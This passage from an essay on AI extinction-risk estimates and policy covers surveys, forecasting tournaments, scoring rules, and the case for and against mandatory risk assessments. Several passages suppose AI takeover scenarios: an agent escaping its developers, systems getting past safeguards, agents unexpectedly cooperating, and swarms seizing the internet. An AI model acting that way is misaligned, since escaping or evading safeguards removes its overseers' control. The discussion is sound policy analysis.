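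Grace doubts that this explains her results. A researcher who believed the risk was 1 in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, although they had probably come across other unlikely events to compare the risk with. These are good reasons to think that most of the researchers meant roughly what they said, but their estimates could still be badly wrong.

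### Who answers

Nine out of ten people invited did not reply, so the researchers who did might be unusually worried. But the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered every participant $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions on extinction. The most convincing check comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they had no obvious reason to use the survey to spread alarm.

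Some bias probably remains. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If those researchers were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the median among all the researchers contacted would be below 10%, but about 34% of them would still put the risk at 10% or more.

A self-selected audience can differ much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees of a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand. AI researchers may be self-selected too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who doubt that AI will ever become very powerful are less likely to spend their careers on it, and including more of them would lower the average.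 The latest survey probably also has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

More replies would not remove an error that everyone shares. With 1,321 answers, the random error in the 2023 mean is only about 0.6 percentage points, so the survey measures the opinions of people like its respondents quite precisely. But those opinions may all be too high or too low. In an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models' answers to the AI Impacts question were much closer together than the human experts' answers. All these models learned from text written by people, probably including news of earlier surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

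### Forecasters who argued for months

A survey respondent may spend a few seconds on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people months in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well at predicting events such as elections and wars. The participants exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, their estimates were as follows:

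| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers reported that few people changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that went beyond AI. If two people disagree about how often human institutions cope with new dangers, learning more about language models may not bring them closer to agreement.

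The superforecasters have better records than subject experts on many political questions, which is a reason to trust them more, but those records come from events that happened within months or a few years. The AI experts know more about AI, though they may have chosen the field because they think it is powerful. The tournament doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

Another approach is expert elicitation, a structured way to get estimates from specialists when data are lacking. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2025 exercise led by MIT researchers, in which 272 experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or very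 severe damage to democracy or privacy, so someone could accept all 18 estimates and still think extinction almost impossible, even though the results sound far more alarming than the tournament's.

### The argument that governments should ignore these numbers

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such figures. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they do not object to forecasting extinction as research. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that does not depend on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and users who lose by the ban can fairly ask where the probability came from. The government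 could point to past cases, a theory or a forecaster's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is good enough.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of cases similar to the one in question. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the result by 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from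 any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A catastrophe that has never happened can be given a probability, but the number depends on which past cases one counts. Under a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if an event has not happened in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Counting 48 major technologies so far, none of which wiped out humanity, gives 1 in 50 for the next, while counting 9,998 smaller inventions gives 1 in 10,000. Both calculations apply the rule correctly, because the rule doesn't specify what to count. Someone else might reject both lists and look at what happened to animals when a more intelligent species arrived.

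A good theory can make up for missing cases. No recorded asteroid impact has come close to ending civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how their frequency falls as their energy rises. They can extend this pattern to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming around the world. The estimated frequency of impacts at least that large gives a reasonable probability for such a catastrophe.

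Forecasters have no similar pattern to extend from small AI accidents to human extinction. Some have tried to calculate when AI could match people by assuming it would need about as much computation as a human brain, then estimating how much a brain performs. Both steps are much less certain than the physics of an impact. Even if both were right, forecasters would learn only when a powerful system might exist, not whether people could control it.

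That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tournament's participants mostly explained their estimates with speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better. The upper-quartile estimate of the risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. Training in forecasting helps people use evidence well, but the participants had little evidence to work with.

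Splitting a catastrophe into steps, as reactor analysts did, reduces the guesswork but does not remove it. If assessors know the probabilities of three steps to within a factor of two, but the fourth could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the overall probability could still vary by a factor of at least 500. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against a single overall figure than against the parts of an assessment supported by evidence.

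They also suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who think AI will be powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They chose not to discuss why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This may be a fair rule for a political debate, but someone who only wants to know the probability has to look for errors in both directions.

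### Why a track record is hard to use

A forecaster who can't explain a probability might still deserve trust if their past forecasts were accurate. Tournament organisers measure this accuracy with scoring rules. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. An average score closer to zero indicates a better record.

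Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show that this rule barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. F knows the true probability of every event and states it. G knows it too but never states a probability below 1%, so G puts a 1 in a million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F is clearly the better forecaster, but it takes an extremely large number of forecasts to show this.

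Only about 1 event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and F and G do equally well on the rest. When G gives a practically impossible event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, G scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01, while F scores almost zero. The gap is smaller when the true probability is closer to 1%, and it averages 0.0025 over all the events below 1%. Since these are a hundredth of all events, F's average advantage is 0.0025 ÷ 100, or 0.000025 per forecast.

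Luck has a far larger effect. Even a perfect forecaster's score on one event typically varies by about 0.5 either way. If F and G each make N forecasts, luck makes the difference between their average scores vary by about 0.7/√N.

| Forecasts each | Typical difference due to luck | F's true advantage | Chance that F is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.000025 | 50.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0007 | 0.000025 | 51% |
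| 100 million | 0.00007 | 0.000025 | 64% |
| 2.2 billion | 0.000015 | 0.000025 | 95% |

Narayanan and Kapoor roughly estimated that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The fuller calculation in the table gives about 2 billion. They estimated a trillion under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, based on squared errors.

However, the example makes the task harder than it has to be. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, so about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If the organisers choose only events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 will do, which would make the tournament large but not impossible. Checking a single forecaster is even simpler. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened,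 so a forecaster who said 1% for all 300 and saw none happen would probably have been too pessimistic.

Organisers can therefore find out who exaggerates small risks in general, but the reference-class problem remains, because a forecaster might exaggerate the chance of bank failures and earthquakes and still be right about AI. To avoid the long wait for results, the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked for forecasts about Covid-19 policies, but it can encourage people to stay close to a published median, whether or not that median is accurate.

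Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize the logarithmic rule because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that. They think this encourages uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range. In fact, the rule rewards them for reporting an average. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 2%, the average is about 1%. By the same reasoning that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed safety reports, this is also the correct overall probability for that person, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk. But a reader would want to know that the 1% comes almost entirely from the 2% figure, which the forecaster only half believes.

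Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, and the public's was 2037. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of this kind of forecast, but warn that a precise question can fail to measure what matters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined probability of 96% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this by performance in graduate exams, though passing an exam is much easier than replacing a worker.

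### Reasons to state a number anyway

Some forecasters reply that officials who reject numbers will instead use words such as "negligible", which people interpret differently. Numbers can mislead people too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower. But because Khan gave a number, everyone could see how far her view was from theirs.

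Numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1 in 10,000, but would raise it to 1 in 100 if an AI agent escaped from its developers and survived on the internet for a month. She must think such an escape has at most a 1% chance, because otherwise her original estimate would have been higher. A pessimist whose estimate would rise only from 10% to 11% may already expect such an escape. An official who hears both views knows to watch for an escape, which people would survive and could learn from.

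This makes a forecast easier to question but does little to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification. A company that loses money because of a restriction can understand exactly what the pessimist believes without having any reason to agree.

A reader who commented on the essay objected more directly that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

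The demand applies to allowing a dangerous experiment as well as to restricting it, because a government that allows one owes a justification to the people it puts at risk without their agreement. They could answer that only restrictions need a justification, but the demand favours inaction only if limiting what a company may do is worse than exposing the public to a possible danger. That is a question about values, which forecasts can't settle.

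### Whether every choice implies a probability

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments cannot avoid guessing, because deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it requires a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes that guess down. She would rather use the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

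In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that a person's degrees of belief show in the bets they are willing to make, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar theory soon afterwards. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells them both tickets takes $1.20 and pays back only $1. To avoid a guaranteed loss like this, people have to choose prices that follow the rules of probability. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but Kaplan and Garrick's comparison with drawing tickets from a basket avoids that problem.

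A policy can imply a probability even if no official states one. Suppose that a precaution costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. For a government that cares only about average costs, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. If such a government refuses to buy it, it is acting as if the chance were 1% or less.

However, the refusal is weaker evidence of the government's probability than it seems. The government may think the precaution would work only half the time, in which case it should refuse at any probability below 2%. It may also object to who would have to pay. Consistency is also a weak test, because two people can both be consistent when one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 1 in 10 million. Ramsey and de Finetti's argument gives officials a good reason to state their assumptions, but it doesn't give the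 people who bear the costs a reason to accept them.

Evidence also suggests that people don't always have a single probability in mind. In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. To win a prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 balls are black. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are black. No single estimate fits both choices. These people seem to prefer bets with known odds, which is understandable, although strict followers of Ramsey would call it a mistake.

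### Ranges in place of single numbers

One way to express this kind of uncertainty is to use a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Someone who knows almost nothing about the black balls can say the chance of drawing one is between 0 and two-thirds. A government can then check whether a policy makes sense throughout the range. If it does, the government doesn't need an exact figure.

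The middle half of the AI experts in the tournament gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. A cheap precaution that is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.1% is justified under all of these estimates. A costly one that is worthwhile only above 5% is justified under some of them, so the range can't settle whether to adopt it. The government could prepare for the worst case, but then the highest estimate would determine the policy, and the government would have to defend that estimate as if it had chosen a single number.

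Using a range of probabilities also requires deciding whose estimates to include. A range that included everyone's would run from Ng's 1 in 10 million to Yudkowsky's near certainty, and very few policies make sense at both ends. A narrower range would exclude some estimates, and the people who made them could demand a reason. A range therefore doesn't settle the argument about evidence, but it does show which policies depend on how that argument is settled.

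Officials also have to ask what a forecast assumes about their own decisions. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1% if governments regulate AI strictly and 20% if they don't, and thinks strict regulation is 90% likely. The overall figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. A minister who saw only the 2.9% might conclude that strict rules were unnecessary, although the forecaster expects the risk to be twenty times higher without them. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why a baseline without intervention is harder to define for AI than for asteroids. People can estimate the risk of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. But without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean.

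A government therefore needs two probability ranges, one with the policy and one without it. The difference between them can be easier to defend than either range. Two people whose estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of 1,000 might still agree that a second, independent monitor would catch half of the dangerous actions the first one missed, because engineers can test that claim.

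Some measures are also worth having for other reasons. Better security at AI companies would prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face even if the risk of extinction were zero, so a government can justify it to someone who thinks the extinction warnings are nonsense. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind. A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify this way, because it would cost a great deal and its main benefit depends on the risk being high. A government would have to explain the weight it gave to the upper end of the range, either to the people who lost by a halt or to the people at risk if it refused one.

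## What is the case for requiring a formal assessment?

A government needs less evidence to require a risk assessment of AI than to halt its development, because an assessment costs far less. Supporters of a requirement therefore argue that nobody has shown a catastrophe to be unlikely enough to ignore, without trying to prove that one is likely. They say the companies building AI should have to assess how likely one is.

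### Big bang, low bar

Price summed up the first part of this case in the slogan "big bang, low bar". The bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may set it aside.
2. The worst failure that people fear from advanced AI is human extinction, so they may set it aside only if it is extremely unlikely.
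3. Nobody has shown that it is extremely unlikely, and some leading researchers believe it isn't.
4. Therefore nobody may set it aside yet.

Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can accept this argument. It places the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger, and they could still meet that burden with good enough evidence.

Price took part of his reasoning from Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science who writes about inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She holds that how much evidence people should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms test many healthy people for heart attacks because missing one could kill someone. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse.

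A simple formula captures the difference. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the danger is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a heart attack is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary test, doctors should test anyone whose chance of having one is above 1 in 1,000. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. Missing a real extinction threat would be so bad that we should act even when its probability is very low, unless false alarms are also extremely harmful.

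Scientists have to decide when they have enough evidence to report a probability, so they can't leave the consequences entirely to officials, as one objection proposes. Suppose that a tester watches an AI agent complete 3,000 tasks and it never tries to escape. This is good evidence that it tries less than about once in 1,000 tasks. That is plenty of assurance for a tool that books restaurants but far too little for one that runs power stations, so the tester can't decide whether to stop testing without considering what the agent will be used for. In a passage that Price quotes, Douglas rejects the idea of shielding scientists from such questions, because everyone else has to think about the consequences of being wrong.

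### The reply to *Nature*

Price mainly criticized the 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Price objected that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concerns of Stuart Russell and other leading scientists, least of all with the certainty that such high stakes demand. He called the dismissal "little short of reckless", though he took no side on how dangerous AI is.

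The editors could answer that they were writing about priorities and made no claim about probability. Price replies that regulators have to deal with both present and future harms, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to study present and future harms together.

Price also compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched against the advice of engineers. NASA's procedures failed, but everyone knew whose job it was to judge the engineers' warning. No institution had that job for AI when Price wrote, so he thought the responsibility fell on anyone with influence over the debate, including scientific journals. A legal requirement would assign the job to a specific person or institution.

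### How low the bar should be

Price looks to commercial aviation for a standard of safety. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, which is roughly one in 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the risk that people should accept from AI that could threaten the species.

It isn't obvious what would count as a flight for AI. If each new model release counts as one, a thousand releases that each just met the standard would together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000. If all of AI development counts as a single flight, Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million over a century just meets the standard, and Hubinger's is at least a million times too high.

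The standard is also very lenient by Price's own principle. A bad airline accident might kill 200 people, and extinction would kill 40 million times as many. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion, it would be about 1 in 400 trillion per flight. Nobody could show that the risk from AI is that low, because the chance of a mistake in their reasoning would be much higher than 1 in 400 trillion. The comparison with aviation is therefore a good reason to investigate AI, but it doesn't provide a good standard for judging the results.

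### Why the assessment should be explicit

Price's argument shows that somebody should look into the danger, but a few executives could do that in an informal conversation. The case for a formal assessment also depends on the claim that people reason better about such risks when they have to write their reasoning down.

Price points out that people cannot avoid a choice when doing nothing is one of the options. A company that releases a model without assessing it still relies on assumptions, for example about how well its safeguards work and how the model will behave around other models. OpenAI expected the agents in its July test to work alone. Reviewers cannot question an assumption like this if it exists only in an engineer's head. If a written assessment had listed it, a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the agents cooperated, although they might not have thought to.

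Writing down the steps also helps opponents see where they disagree. In the invented example below, a worried researcher and a sceptic estimate the chance of an AI takeover. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Worried researcher | Sceptic | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build a system capable of taking over | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Training gives it goals that conflict with people's | 50% | 25% | 2 |
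| It gets past the safeguards | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| People fail to regain control | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| All four | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

If these two compared only their totals, they would know that they differed by a factor of 1,000 but not why. Comparing each step would show that they disagree mostly about safeguards, which engineers can test. If tests persuaded the sceptic to raise the estimate for safeguards from 1% to 10%, the sceptic's total would rise to 1 in 1,000. They might instead discover that the sceptic rejects the whole list of steps. Testing safeguards wouldn't settle that disagreement, but they would at least know to stop arguing about safeguards.

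Sceptics have their own reason to want a formal assessment. Two of them argue in Breakthrough Journal that close study of a new danger usually shows it to be more like old ones than people admit, and that the remedies are less sweeping than the alarm suggested. If this is true of AI, a formal assessment would support their case.

### Why companies should have to do it

Companies could carry out such assessments voluntarily, and some do. The argument for making them compulsory is about who bears the risk:

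1. Nobody should expose other people to a possibly catastrophic risk without making a serious effort to find out how large it is.
2. Companies that build frontier AI may be exposing everyone to such a risk.
3. Competition gives each company a reason to skimp on this work unless its rivals have to do it too.
4. Therefore governments should require it of all of them.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the first premise with a taxi ride. A bridge is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills you and the two family members beside you. No sane passenger would agree. The driver does ask first, whereas AI developers have not asked the people they may put at risk. The story also assumes that the passenger knows the risk is 1%, while people dispute how large the risk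 from AI is. But a passenger who didn't know the risk would have even more reason to refuse until somebody had looked at the gap.

The third premise depends on how companies behave. A company that delays a product to study its risks may lose customers to one that doesn't, while the benefit of its caution goes mostly to people outside the company. A company that cared only about its own survival would consider just a small part of what everyone else could lose. Some companies may study the risks carefully anyway, to protect their reputations or because their staff insist on it, but the public can't rely on all of them to.

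In 2025 Tegmark proposed that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate "the Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He also wants several companies to agree on a standard method, because he thinks this would create the political pressure needed to make them all comply.

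Tegmark named the constant after Arthur Compton, whose limit of about three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere probably had no calculation behind it. A law that required only a number would encourage companies to publish one without calculating it. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own figure is 90%. If a company announced one in a million without showing its calculations, the public would be no better able to judge who was right. The common method is the useful part of his proposal because it would let outsiders compare the companies' assumptions.

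### When an assessment pays for itself

An assessment is worth having, on average, when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the assessment removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the assessment. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000, an assessment removes 1% of it, and 8 billion lives are at stake. The expected saving is 1/100,000 × 1/100 × 8 billion, or 800 lives.

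In other words, the assessment lowers each person's chance of being killed by 1 in 10 million. If people would pay an average of 10 cents each for that, which values a life at $1 million, the assessment is worth $800 million.

Most of the doubt about this calculation should be about r. An assessment reduces risk only if it leads someone to act differently. Suppose it has a 20% chance of revealing a serious flaw that the developers would otherwise have missed, they then have a 50% chance of fixing the flaw, and the flaw accounts for 10% of the total risk. Multiplying these gives the 1% in the example. If the developers never act on what they learn, r is zero and the assessment is worthless, however large the risk is. If a reassuring report makes them careless, r is negative.

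The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made a similar point about the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Under one of the 23 principles, efforts to plan for and reduce AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", or p × L in the formula. In an interview for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), Soares replied that the attention people give a risk should depend on how useful that attention is. A smaller risk may deserve more attention if people can do little about the larger one.

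Any delay also counts against the assessment. If a new AI model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, a one-month delay would lead to about 830 more deaths, slightly more than the 800 that the assessment prevents. Companies can avoid much of this delay by assessing a model while they are still developing it, as reactor designers do with PRA.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a planner who acts on behalf of all humanity and weighs faster economic growth against the chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone. In their model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be reduced to zero.

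This last result holds if wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, because a richer future then can't make up for a serious chance of extinction. If wellbeing can rise without limit, the gains from AI can outweigh the risk of extinction, although the planner would still pay heavily to lower that risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. Their work supports a large value for L but leaves r open, because they don't estimate how much an assessment would reduce the risk.

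### Pascal's mugging

Critics of this kind of arithmetic worry that it can justify anything. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mugger who has no weapon and asks Pascal for his wallet, promising to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. Someone who describes a big enough disaster could use the same reasoning to demand any precaution, however absurd the story.

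Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, raised this problem in Conn's article. He said that if a risk affects everyone in the world but has a probability of only 0.000001%, the large numbers will "break the formula every time". But his example doesn't break the formula. That probability is 1 in 100 million, so with 8 billion lives at stake the average loss is 80 lives. An assessment that removed 1% of the risk would save less than one life on average.

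Lin's worry is much more serious if the loss includes people who might live in the future. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, the same assessment would save an average of a million lives, and almost any cost would look small. Supporters of a requirement can avoid this by counting only people alive now. They would give up one of the main reasons to think extinction is uniquely bad, but a case that works without future generations will persuade more people.

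Price himself answers that Pascal's mugging depends on tiny probabilities, and those people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Some claims have since become more extreme. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, according to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer "Destroyer of Worlds" Moment*. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate of the risk was 10%, were mostly academics without company ties, and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

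But a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a large reward. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the percentages guesswork and objects that numbers make a prediction seem mathematical when it isn't. It also says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. Price can accept both points, because the threshold for requiring an assessment is low enough that even a heavily discounted estimate can meet it. Someone who gives the experts who say 10% only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and assumes there is no risk if they are wrong, should still put the risk at 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the figure that gave an expected saving of 800 lives.

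Price admits that any practical answer to the mugging problem must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. Pascal has no reason to think the mugger knows anything about enormous rewards. Irving and Hubinger, however, have spent years working on AI, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face support some of the early steps in the scenarios they fear. This is enough to distinguish their warnings from the mugger's claim, though not to establish a probability of 10% or 50%.

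### Investigating and restricting

A September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire makes a more moderate objection. It accepts that people should seriously investigate Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet, particularly because he has access to the most capable models. But it calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and argues that analysts must examine capability, likelihood and consequence separately, since the severity of an outcome doesn't make it likely.

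Price holds that the severity of an outcome lowers the probability at which people should act, but doesn't change how probable the outcome is. A doctor who finds a lump with a 5% chance of being cancer will order a biopsy because cancer is serious. That seriousness doesn't raise the 5% chance or justify starting chemotherapy before the results arrive.

Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, while the commentary puts it on people who warn of it. Price has the better argument on whether to investigate, because investigation is how people would get extraordinary evidence. The commentary is more persuasive on whether to restrict AI, because a restriction imposes large and certain burdens on people who may reasonably doubt the warnings. The commentary also observes that most people can't assess frontier models themselves and have to trust the companies that build them,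 which strengthens the case for making those companies document their evidence.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also criticises some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for calling for "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them.

The break-even formula gives a separate threshold for each measure. The costs and effects in this table are invented. A life again counts as $1 million, so the loss of 8 billion lives is $8 quadrillion.

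| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess one frontier model | $10 million | 1% | 1 in 8 million |
| Delay frontier models for some months | $100 billion | 10% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Halt development for years | $20 trillion | 50% | 1 in 200 |

With these numbers, Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million falls just short of justifying even the assessment. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would justify the assessment and the delay but not the halt, and the AI experts' median of 3% would justify all three. A government that trusted the formula completely would accept a halt costing $20 trillion at a risk of only 1 in 200, which will strike many people as proof that the commentary is right about extinction distorting the arithmetic. A supporter of assessments doesn't have to accept such a halt. An assessment is worthwhile at a risk 40,000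 times lower than the halt requires, so the case for it can hold even if the estimates are badly wrong, and it restricts people's freedom much less.

However, a requirement to assess can turn into a restriction. Suppose a company honestly assesses its new model and can't tell whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If the law lets the company release the model anyway, the assessment may change very little. If the law forbids release until the company proves that the risk is low, it goes beyond the burden of proof Price wanted for ignoring a danger and imposes one for building anything. Lawmakers have to decide what happens after an inconclusive result, and many results will be inconclusive because AI is so poorly understood.

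## What is the case against requiring one?

Opponents of a requirement include people who want almost no new rules for AI and people who want far stricter ones. The two groups share few premises, so a reply that satisfies a critic who fears that assessments would hold back a useful technology may not satisfy one who wants the technology banned.

### Lists with gaps

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can add up only the accidents that analysts have thought of. Reactor analysts can work from drawings that show each pipe that might leak, break or block. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable drawings, and customers use it in ways its developers never planned. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that nobody can identify all the potential harms of a language model beforehand,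 because even its developers don't know why it produces a particular output. At best, developers can manage the harms they have already met or can anticipate, such as biased answers.

The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore concluded that an assessment covering only some of the possible accidents gives a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a law sets a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the listed accidents add up to 1 in 1,000, and the estimates are sound, the system fails whatever the analysts have left out. If they add up to 1 in 100,000, the system still hasn't passed, because the missing accidents could bring the total above the threshold. An incomplete assessment can justify stopping a system but not approving it, which is a problem for any law that would treat a low total as permission.

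Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" accidents is little help, since frontier AI has too short a record to put a useful limit on their likelihood. Safety engineers have a better reply, which is to list dangerous conditions instead of routes to disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that many accidents happen while every part of a system works as intended, and advises engineers to look for states of the whole system from which an accident could follow. One such state is an agent having internet access that nobody authorised, whether it gained that access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a tip from another agent. Engineers can watch for this state and cut the connection without having predicted the route. A list of states is much shorter than a list of routes, though somebody still has to think of the states.

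### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a deeper reason to distrust such lists in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island. He argued that major accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Operators of such a system struggle to understand what is going wrong and have no time to find out.

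Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, says his test for recognising one is whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact.

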